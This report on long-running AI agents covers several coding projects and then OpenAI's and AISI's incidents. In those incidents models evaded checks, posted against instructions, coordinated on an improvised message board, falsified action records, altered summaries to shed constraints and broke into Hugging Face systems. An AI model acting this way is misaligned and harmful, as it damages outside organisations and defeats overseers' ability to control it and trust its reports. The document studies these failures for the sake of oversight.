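Companies that build agents also use them for their own work, and some have published accounts of projects that agents worked on for days or weeks. Most of the studies so far set out to find failures, but these accounts include long runs that worked, which helps put the failures in proportion. However, the companies chose which projects to describe and have an interest in selling agents.

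### Translating Bun into Rust

In May 2026, agents translated Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) explains that Zig programmers must release memory by hand, and that mistakes with this kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

Between 3 and 14 May, about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 Claude agents running at once, translated Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig and got its whole test suite to pass on six platforms. The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

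Each workflow went through a list of small jobs, such as translating one file. One agent did the job, two others looked for mistakes, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and were told to assume it was wrong. Cognition's review agent also did best without the coding agent's context.

Sumner, the only engineer supervising, spent three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on 3 of the 1,448 files, and then monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code himself. Two minutes into the full translation, agents started using version-control commands that disrupted each other's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he wanted the code to compile, agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He told the reviewers to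 reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

The project also had an unusually good existing test suite, which worked for both versions of Bun and made more than a million checks. Even so, the translation introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did), mostly where code looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, Rust removed a necessary step from the release builds meant for users but kept it in the debug builds that developers use to find faults, so only the release builds failed. Sumner reports that the team has fixed all 19.

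Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so his account also advertises his employer's product. But Anthropic itself relies on the result. Sumner writes that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and the software developer Willison (2026) found evidence for this in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number that had not yet been released. Claude Code's use of the Rust version doesn't show how many bugs remain.

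### A compiler and a browser

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After two weeks, at a cost of just under $20,000, they had a 100,000-line compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. There was no orchestrator, so each agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder.

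Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, left the programming to the agents and spent most of his effort on their tests and working environment. When the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so 16 agents made no more progress than one would have. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, for most of the kernel's files and left each agent a different set to debug. The agents' finished compiler still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on some processors, and new features often broke old ones. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Willison (2026) reports that Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

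The project ran for two weeks, but no single agent did. The harness started nearly 2,000 sessions, each with an empty context and the notes that earlier sessions had left. Even if all 16 agents had worked around the clock, the average session would have lasted

$$\frac{16 \times 14 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{2{,}000} \approx 2.7 \text{ hours}$$

The Bun workflows also divided the project into small jobs. Each long run of the hybrid system consisted of much shorter runs by individual agents, which probably avoided some of the problems that long histories cause.

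Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tool company Cursor, announced in January 2026 that a swarm of agents had worked for a week without human intervention and built a web browser that "kind of works". His post got over 6 million views (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, gave the first technical account in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, which puts it at over a million lines of code. He told Willison (2026), in *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. People could stop a run but not steer it.

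The claim about human intervention is true of the run itself, but people did a lot of work beforehand. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes several failed designs and repeated changes to the instructions. In one early design, agents of equal rank claimed work in a single shared file. They failed to release their claims when they were done, so 20 agents slowed to the pace of one to three. None of them took on the difficult tasks. Carlini's agents had less trouble claiming tasks, perhaps because each task had its own file. In Cursor's final design, planning agents gave tasks to workers that didn't communicate with one another. Lin found that this system still needed periodic fresh starts to counter drift.

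Outsiders were less impressed with the browser. emsh.cat's *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) objected that Cursor had provided no working version, build instructions or reproducible demonstration. A week later, Lin showed Willison the browser loading Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably, with JavaScript off because the agents hadn't finished that part. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, in the bottom 5% of systems the firm sees. The firm sells such analyses, though, and Cursor had presented the browser as an experiment.

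| Project | Automatic checks | Main human work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | A test suite written for the old version | Translation rules and 11 days of monitoring | In use, with 19 known regressions, since fixed |
| C compiler | Existing test suites and comparison with GCC | Tests and working environment | Compiles Linux, with some help from GCC |
| Browser | Web standards, screenshots and Rust's compiler | Redesigning the harness and rewriting instructions | Loads some pages, but the code is hard to maintain |

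The results were best where agents could check their work most thoroughly. The three projects used different models and budgets, so they can't establish that checking caused the better results. But thorough checking would explain why translating a program went so well, since the old program defines the right answer.

Cursor also sells long runs to customers, and its *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) lists jobs that took between 25 and 52 hours. The agent first proposes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can ruin a day's work. Cursor reports that these agents produced much larger pull requests than other agents did, and that users merged them at comparable rates. The merge rates are more informative than the testimonials published with them, but a merge shows only that someone accepted the code. In an earlier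 project, Cursor's agents spent over three weeks moving its own code to a different web framework. The resulting code passed the automated tests but still needed careful human review.

### How long people let agents run

Long runs are rare in ordinary use. The best data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026), which measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median was about 45 seconds. The length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to about 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January.

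The data come from interactive sessions, so they probably leave out projects such as Carlini's, in which a script started every session. Turn length is also an imperfect measure of independence, since a faster model may finish the same work sooner.

As people gained experience with the agent, they more often let it act without any manual approval. Those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this had risen to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. They may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which would need more correction.

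Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than people interrupted it. This is reassuring if it asked at the right moments, but the study could not establish whether it did.

The researchers also sampled 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and had Claude classify them. About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way, though the true share is probably lower because Claude tended to see human involvement where there was none. People were involved in a smaller share of calls for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). 80% of all calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions.

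Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. That is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. At the average rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would take

$$200 \times 0.008 = 1.6$$

irreversible ones. The rate surely varies a lot between agents, since one that answers customers sends emails all day and one that edits code can usually undo its changes. Most irreversible actions are also harmless.

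Anthropic argues that existing models could handle more independence than people give them. One reason is that the longest turns grew steadily, without jumping when new models came out. Another is that interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled. Better models could account for much of that second change. Anthropic also couldn't link customers' individual tool calls into whole runs, so its data provide little evidence on whether a series of low-risk actions led to harm.

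### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI described a problem with a general-purpose model it had built to work by itself for very long periods. In May, the company had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI then let some of its staff use the model under monitoring, and the model behaved in ways that no pre-deployment test had revealed.

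In one internal evaluation, the model took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the size of the changes made during training. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. But the contest instructs participants to submit results as a pull request on GitHub, where anyone can read them. The model followed the contest's instructions and opened a pull request.

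OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of these came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which used the idea while another company was testing it on the same contest. OpenAI's agent had passed a discovery to an agent from another company through a public code repository, even though OpenAI had forbidden the post. As far as anyone knows, the disclosure did no harm.

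In another case, the model was working on a problem that other systems had already solved, and it tried to retrieve their private solutions from the computers that ran the evaluation. An automatic check blocked its first attempt, but it continued and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to avoid the check. In both cases, the model got past technical limits that should have stopped it.

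OpenAI's first lesson is that a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome. Suppose an agent may read customer records and send emails. Both actions are routine, but emailing the records to a stranger leaks private data. A safeguard that judges each action separately has to block useful work or risk missing the leak. This lesson fits the case of the private solutions better than the GitHub post, because posting outside Slack was itself forbidden.

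The second lesson is that training can reduce the forgetting of instructions that OpenAI had seen on long runs.

### Persistence or forgetting

An agent that breaks a rule may have forgotten it, and may stop as soon as someone repeats it. But a persistent agent may know about the rule and keep looking for a way around it, which calls for a different remedy.

Persistence matters because repeated attempts add up. If each attempt to get past a restriction has an independent 1% chance of success, an agent that gives up after 5 attempts succeeds about 5% of the time. One that makes 200 attempts succeeds with probability

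$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

The numbers are invented, but they show how a more persistent model can cause a new kind of incident even if it has the same goals as earlier models. OpenAI's account of the GitHub post fits this. The model took an hour to find a way to make the post, while earlier models gave up on that part of the task. Those models had presumably also been trying to submit a pull request, so the goal was not new.

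Persistence therefore explains why the model succeeded, but not why it tried to post on GitHub at all. It may have forgotten the instruction to use only Slack, as agents often did in the compaction experiments when a summary left a rule out. It could also have remembered the instruction but wrongly followed the contest's conflicting rules. The user's instruction should have taken priority, but the contest's rules were specific to the task and described the normal way to submit a result.

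OpenAI doesn't report whether the Slack instruction was still in the model's context or whether the model mentioned it in its reasoning. Rerunning the task from shortly before the post would help show whether the model forgot that instruction or posted because it conflicted with the GitHub instruction in the contest's rules. Forgetting would be the likelier cause if repeating the Slack instruction prevented the post, and the conflict would be likelier if the model obeyed only with the GitHub instruction removed.

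Forgetting doesn't explain the case of the private solutions well, because the model described the check it was trying to avoid. The improvement after memory training suggests that forgetting contributed to some failures, but OpenAI gives no figures and doesn't say whether the training would have prevented either of these two failures. Persistence explains more of what OpenAI describes. Better memory would probably help an agent that has lost track of a rule, but an agent that treats rules as obstacles also needs training to stop and ask.

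### Four changes and restored access

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes. It turned the observed failures into new evaluations. It trained the model to take fewer unwanted actions without permission, partly by training it to remember instructions. It also added its trajectory monitor and made long sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

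To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It caught considerably more of the unwanted actions with the new safeguards than before, and judged those still missed to be low in severity. In one missed case, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to shut down every process it could on the machine it was using, but the command timed out. The low rating in the second case may partly reflect luck, because the case would have looked worse if the command had worked.

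The replay is useful evidence that the safeguards work on known problems, but it can't show how well they handle new ones, which were the reason for the pause. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, so some replays may have gone well by chance. Because OpenAI changed both the model and the monitoring, nobody outside the company can tell how much each change contributed to the model's later behaviour.

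OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had not seen the model get around the safeguards in any serious way. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and was still adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing failures that it could have kept quiet, and it has little reason to invent them. But it selected the examples, rated their severity itself and named no outside investigator who had checked the account. It also doesn't say how many runs took place before the pause or after it. If $n$ independent runs contain no serious incident, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about

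$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 runs without an incident, the incident rate could still be as high as 1%, compared with 0.01% after 30,000 runs. Several weeks without an incident could involve either number of runs, depending on how much the staff used the model.

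## The July 2026 case in which 1,200 OpenAI agents shared a message board

In the same month, agents in another OpenAI evaluation built an unauthorised message board, and several hundred of them used it to organise an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This time OpenAI let outside investigators examine the case, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote, read and reasoned. OpenAI's own technical report, published on the same day, 26 August, also covers the weeks before and after.

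### Isolated agents with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment that should have isolated it from the internet and the other agents. Some had budgets that let them run for days. About 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. The rest apparently ran GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests to measure everything the models could do.

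Many of the tasks had no solution, which left agents that rarely give up with plenty of time to explore their sandboxes. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the flaws cannot be used to obtain the flag, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to end up on the board.

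All the sandboxes shared a store of software packages. The store didn't keep its users apart, so agents could see what others had fetched. Agents could also create folders there, and a folder's name could hold a short message.

Agents had built a similar board before. On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and added their own. They could do this without hacking anything because OpenAI had given them all the same login. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an evaluation whose agents were using the store as a message board, and the staff decided to let it continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the store. OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of it and on 6 July switched to a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident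 response didn't yet understand the board's significance. The evaluations resumed on 7 July.

By the afternoon of 8 July, new agents were again leaving each other messages, using a different method. About five hours later, an agent that didn't know about those messages started the board that became the main one. Two independent starts within a few hours suggest that the board didn't depend on one unusual agent. The new agents couldn't have read the old messages, but OpenAI had trained the internal model during the weeks the first board existed. Wiping the store removed the messages but not whatever the model had learned from using them.

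### From a request for help to 70,000 messages

The agent that founded the main board named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task. It had worked out that its assigned flaw could never reveal the flag, because the program discards the output that the flaw affects. It had also noticed other agents using the store and reasoned that some might have the same or a related task. In its first message, it asked for ideas.

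Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Some newcomers reacted with excitement, and one wrote in its reasoning, "We've found other agents!" The founder thought many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment. It apparently didn't realise that most of them had found its own board.

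Messages stayed in the store after the agents that wrote them had stopped, so other agents could still find the board by looking in the right place. Much of the board's later growth came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July.

More than half of the messages shared information or ideas, and over a quarter were questions or requests. Most of the sharing was about ways to cheat. Some agents worked together on the intended solution, which they also weren't supposed to do, and agents with identical tasks formed teams. The messages were strings of capital letters and abbreviations that an outsider can barely follow, but other agents often seemed to understand them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already had much of the context in common, because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks.

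### How the agents organised themselves

Nobody had given these agents an orchestrator, roles or rules. They developed all three in about four days.

Most agents began by choosing a short name based on their task, and they kept it so that others could reply to them and remember what they had done. But anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action that the other hadn't ordered. Within hours, agents were signing important messages cryptographically, which let readers check that two messages came from the same author. Nineteen agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader trusted a signature without checking it.

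Not every repeated behaviour on the shared board spread from one agent to another, as the history of personal mailboxes shows. An agent created one on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. Five hours later, another agent created a mailbox, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. That mailbox came into use. About eight hours after its creation, an agent looked at a similar one and decided to copy "this new convention", in the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning.

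Agents also passed on work before their budgets ran out. About ten hours after the board began, a new agent with the same task and much more budget left introduced itself to the founder and asked for its notes. The founder decided that the new agent could take over the research and posted a compressed file of findings and unfinished projects. The second agent treated the founder as its predecessor, and the file worked like persistent memory, except that it carried work from one agent to another.

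The newcomer soon became the board's most important coordinator. It wrote in its reasoning of "too many duplicate efforts" and sent hundreds of assignments to particular agents. While it was active, it sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July as other agents took on similar roles. The agents it chose often delegated parts of the work to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work traceable to the newcomer. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to a half.

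Agents protected shared files and equipment by naming an owner for each, and used words such as HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to forbid an action. In one team, only agent B was allowed to change a certain file. The file disappeared and B didn't answer. A teammate, D, had a backup but hesitated to break the rule, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" D looked up how the team had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown and restored the file when nobody objected. B later returned, thanked D and took over again. Cursor's early agents, which had equal rank, had got stuck on a similar problem.

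The rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, too little time for anyone to reply. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have reached. But the agents never found a general way to pass their impossible tasks, and the investigators couldn't tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents.

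### A shared mistake about the scoring

The group spent most of its effort trying to get past a check that didn't exist. According to Greenblatt (2026), the agents had a way to cheat on every task within four hours, by working out the flag without attacking the program. They didn't think they could use it, because their instructions said that only exploiting the specified flaw counted, and the published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect that a model would read their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI ran no such check, so an agent that submitted the flag would have received full marks.

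Agents called the imagined scorer "causal" because they thought it traced how the flag had been found. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag by the wrong route, since they expected the scorer to find the first mention and disqualify the agent. They warned newcomers not to look. From the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, most activity on the board went into making a cheat look legitimate. Agents learned to falsify parts of the records of their own actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contain falsified entries, all apparently small tests.

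The agents held on to the mistake because none of them could test it. An agent's run ended when it submitted an answer, so no agent could come back and report its score. They were better at correcting beliefs that events could contradict. For example, their sandboxes sometimes restarted without warning, and several agents said they had found a pattern. When one predicted restart did not happen, others quickly rejected the theory.

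A majority vote wouldn't have helped either, because nearly all the agents ran the same model and relied on the same paper. Unlike the AI Village agents that believed in an imaginary contact list, these agents had a document that seemed to support their belief. Although the belief was reasonable, they acted on it unreasonably, because an agent that followed its instructions would have reported that the task was impossible.

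### Agents that risked their own tasks

To learn how the scoring worked, the group needed agents to try experiments that might end their own runs. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left. Many volunteered. On 9 July, an agent agreed to try to trigger a restart and promised to report the result. It never posted again, and within about ten minutes others were warning everyone not to repeat the test.

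Recruiters sometimes applied pressure. One agent had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A second agent told the first that it was already poisoned and had nothing to lose, while the result would save hundreds. The first agent noted that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but it decided to keep its promise. The investigators didn't confirm that it went through with the experiment.

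Because these agents falsely believed they had no chance of passing, they thought they were sacrificing nothing by helping the others. In fact, each could have passed by submitting the flag it already knew.

The agents' willingness to help also had limits. The agent that first proposed one kind of risky experiment prepared to run it on itself, estimated that the risk to its own task outweighed the small benefit, and cancelled it minutes before submitting its answer. Yet the investigators saw little free-riding. Most agents shared discoveries that did not help with their own tasks, and very few asked for anything in return.

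### Why nearly every established participant joined the attack

OpenAI reports that on 8 July agents were already trying to fetch material related to their tasks from Hugging Face and asking for it on the board. The search for logins began on 9 July, when the founder noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing other agents' attempts at a similar test and asked on the board whether anybody had a login. Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems and took private data. About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, over 90% joined, some perhaps only briefly. At first, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. The share rose quickly on the morning of 11 July, after one agent found a way in and another confirmed it.

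Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and tag the reasons they gave. An agent could have several:

| Reason in the agent's own reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Logins or equipment that might be useful generally | 66 |
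| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Getting the target program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these tags carefully. They conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. This was the main motive for about 60 of the 100, while about 30 mainly wanted solutions or records. OpenAI says the agents were trying to find or steal the answers. The investigators' reading is better supported, because they counted motives and the agents could already produce the flags. But the two motives overlap, since a record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and how the scorer had treated it. Both goals are narrow, so the case gives little support to Anderson's argument about ambitious groups.

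Agents often wrote that what they were doing was outside their task. The investigators looked for such statements in samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it isn't certain that all of the roughly 480 established participants recognised that they were outside their task. None of the agents in the samples concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test.

Peer influence is the most obvious explanation for why they joined anyway. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but went on because "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents that arrived during the attack soon joined. The board could have influenced them by making the attack seem acceptable or by providing a method that worked. Participation jumped just after such a method appeared, which fits both explanations. Only 21 of the 100 agents mentioned helping others, although an agent can be influenced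 by its peers without writing that down.

Such behaviour had not always involved a group of agents. On 13 May, during training, an agent searching for a missing file used a Hugging Face login that somebody had accidentally made public. In its account, OpenAI does not mention another agent suggesting this.

Much of the 90% is due to selection. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, meaning at least 20,000, so the 1,200 on the board were at most 6% of them and the 700 attackers at most 3.5%. Most had come to the board looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and the 533 had then stayed for hours, so their response is a poor guide to how a typical agent would respond to the same messages. But selection can't explain the timing, because the same agents had been on the board on 10 July, when few of them were attacking Hugging Face.

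Correlated failure is another explanation, since nearly all of them ran the same model and many instances may have been willing to attack without any persuasion. A rough calculation suggests that the model mattered. A search for transcripts that mentioned the main board found 1,074 from the internal model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. If 5% of the 700 attackers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, then

$$\frac{0.05 \times 700}{122} \approx 29\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.95 \times 700}{1{,}074} \approx 62\%$$

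are the shares of each model's agents on the board that joined. The inputs are rounded, and the two groups may have differed in their budgets or in when they started, so this is only a hint.

Training may also have taught the agents to defer to one another. OpenAI trains its models to work with subagents through an official tool. A subagent normally succeeds by carrying out the request it receives, and an assignment on the message board looks much like such a request. But an orchestrator passes on work that a user wanted, and the coordinator on the board was not acting for any user. A model that has learned to carry out requests from other agents, but not to check where their authority comes from, would treat both kinds of request alike.

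An OpenAI researcher suggested to the investigators that such training could explain the agents' behaviour, but testing the idea was outside their scope. Related evidence from OpenAI shows that agents in training had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels when the official tool was switched off, and that training had then reinforced this. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't, became much more common. OpenAI believes the habit grew out of training with the official tool.

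That evidence concerns talking to other agents, while the signs of obeying them come from the board itself. One agent reasoned that it should "obey collective" when a coordinator wanted it to sacrifice its run. Another felt free to explore some logins it had found because there was no HOLD on them on the board. But only a quarter of the 100 agents gave an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining the attack, so deference probably explains the sacrifices better than it explains the attack.

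The agents were probably willing to attack mostly because they shared a model and because of how they came to the board. They got the method and the timing from the board. It is unknown how much seeing other agents take part added to their willingness. To find out, researchers could give new agents impossible tasks and show all of them the posted method, but let only half see that others were already using it. The same experiment could test deference by varying whether each request came from a peer or from an official orchestrator.

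### Agents that declined or held back

At least one agent refused completely to take part, after seeing that another agent was probably uploading harmful datasets to Hugging Face and judging this to be malicious. A second agent found that it could restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and chose not to, but it kept using the stolen login.

One agent had gained access to somebody's email account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask politely for access. It asked for consent on the message board. Another agent vetoed the idea because deceiving a real person would be social engineering, and the first agent obeyed. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the first working Hugging Face logins and the way in. It evidently had some ethical limits, but it is odd that they ruled out the email and not the break-in. It may have learned a clear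 rule against deceiving people and a weaker one against breaking into computers during a hacking test.

These cases also show that the group could have restrained itself. A single veto stopped the email, but the investigators describe no similar veto of the attack as a whole.

No agent warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six in all the transcripts that considered it. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task, and others saw no way to do it. A few raised their concerns on the message board instead, treating it as the authority to which problems should be reported. One called there for urgent containment after it saw a private key in some logs.

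### How the group ended and what it left behind

Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the last of the eleven that the analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack. The investigators think some outside process ended these runs, but they don't know which. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

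After 13 July, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and, like the earlier agents, began signing messages. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different internal model found files that earlier agents had left in the store and used them to regain control of the store. An alert that day finally led the company to the cause. OpenAI then stopped the evaluation and disabled 311 sections of the store that agents had used for messages. Ending every run would not have been enough, because the files also held what the agents had learned.

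### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the use of message boards in training, the events of 19 July or the quality of OpenAI's response, and OpenAI is the only source on those matters.

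On the second visit, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which covered about 30% of the relevant activity. The last visit brought the total to about 1,300, and they learned only then that agents had succeeded in falsifying records. To check how complete the new collection was, they picked 100 messages at random and found a certain or likely author for 99. They conclude that the collection includes the authors of well over 95% of the messages, though a sample of 100 can't quite rule out that 5% are missing. Many transcripts also have gaps.

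A typical transcript was too long for anyone to read, often millions of words or word fragments, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. These agents made errors that took some time to notice. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described an agent's deceptive submission to Hugging Face without making clear that it was deceptive, and a second reviewer then suggested that the first had exaggerated the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators found no sign that it lied to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

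They also couldn't run the internal model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident. They could read what agents had written but couldn't change one message and see whether an agent still joined the attack. This limitation matters most when judging the agents' motives, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what led to its choice.

Finally, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many other passages, and it withheld some figures, such as the size of the agents' budgets. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, nothing important to their conclusions is missing. They took no payment, but OpenAI provided the computing for their analysis, worth about $400,000. They also admit that they made some drafting decisions partly to avoid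 discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, though they stand by their findings. The timeline, the scale and the existence of coordination are hard to doubt because thousands of saved messages support them, but the counts of motives are much less certain.

### The UK institute's runs and public websites

Two weeks later, agents from two companies tried to contact others through public websites. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had deliberately given its agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. AISI's *Incident Report* describes sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The tests ran from 25 to 28 July and, according to the technical paper that Willison quotes, consisted of 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. None of the unauthorised actions succeeded, and AISI knows of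 no harm.

eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of the runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol for 2. These counts would rank the two models only if each had a similar number of runs. The actions were clustered. If they had fallen on the 122 runs at random, one would expect about 18 runs to contain at least one, so an agent that had taken one unauthorised action was probably more likely to take another.

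Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents. Another attempted prompt injections to take control of other AI systems. Both used a public website to try to reach agents they knew nothing about. An offer to work together is much less than a working board with 1,200 participants, but these agents were outside OpenAI's research environment, so it is harder to blame the July board entirely on one model's training or one badly designed package store.

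OpenAI's agents also exchanged some files through public datasets on Hugging Face and through an account with another company's storage service. Wijk and colleagues think that only a small minority of the communication took place outside the package store. Several OpenAI researchers told them that the models involved had tended to improvise message boards of various kinds since at least May.

Public websites could matter more in future, because a developer can wipe its own store but can't easily delete what its agents have posted on other people's sites. Agents from different companies can also meet on public websites. This happened by accident through the result that OpenAI's long-running model posted on GitHub.

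Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that people were lumping together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents had found a way out, whereas AISI had deliberately provided one. In both cases, he said, "they weren't being monitored". This is only partly true of OpenAI. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff had traced it to agents using a message board but didn't see agents talking to each other as a reason to stop the evaluation.

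## Measures for long runs and for communication between agents

Agents usually learn their goal, their limits and who is writing to them from another agent's text or an earlier summary. Such text is easy to lose or fake, so several measures move this information into ordinary software, which copies a rule word for word and checks a login the same way every time. Other tasks, such as deciding whether another agent's claim is true, have to rely on training and human judgement. Researchers have tested only some of these measures, and rarely in groups of agents that run for days.

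### Handoffs with a fixed form

An agent that passes on unfinished work usually describes it in its own words, whether to another agent or to itself before compaction. These summaries often leave out rules and doubts, and can add unwanted instructions. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes an unreleased OpenAI model that altered the summaries it used to continue its work so that it could "disregard its normal constraints". OpenAI found 27 altered summaries. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered this on 9 August 2026, a month after it found that instances of GPT-5.6 Sol in training had used their summaries to hide mistakes from the user.

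A structured handoff replaces the free summary with a form. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey of safety research, list goals, constraints and budgets as separate items in an agent's specification. If a handoff also keeps them separate, the harness can copy them exactly, and the agent only has to write the parts that have changed. Suppose an agent that is moving a company's web service to Rust hands the invoice module to a new agent:

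| Field | Content | Who writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Convert the invoice module to Rust and keep its interface unchanged | Harness, from the developer's request |
| Limits | Don't touch the billing tables; spend at most $200 | Harness, from the developer's request |
| State | 14 of 19 files converted, with a link to the latest test results | Agent |
| Sources | "Customer numbers are unique" comes from a comment in the old code, which nobody has checked | Agent |
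| Open doubts | One test fails in about one run out of ten, for unknown reasons | Agent |
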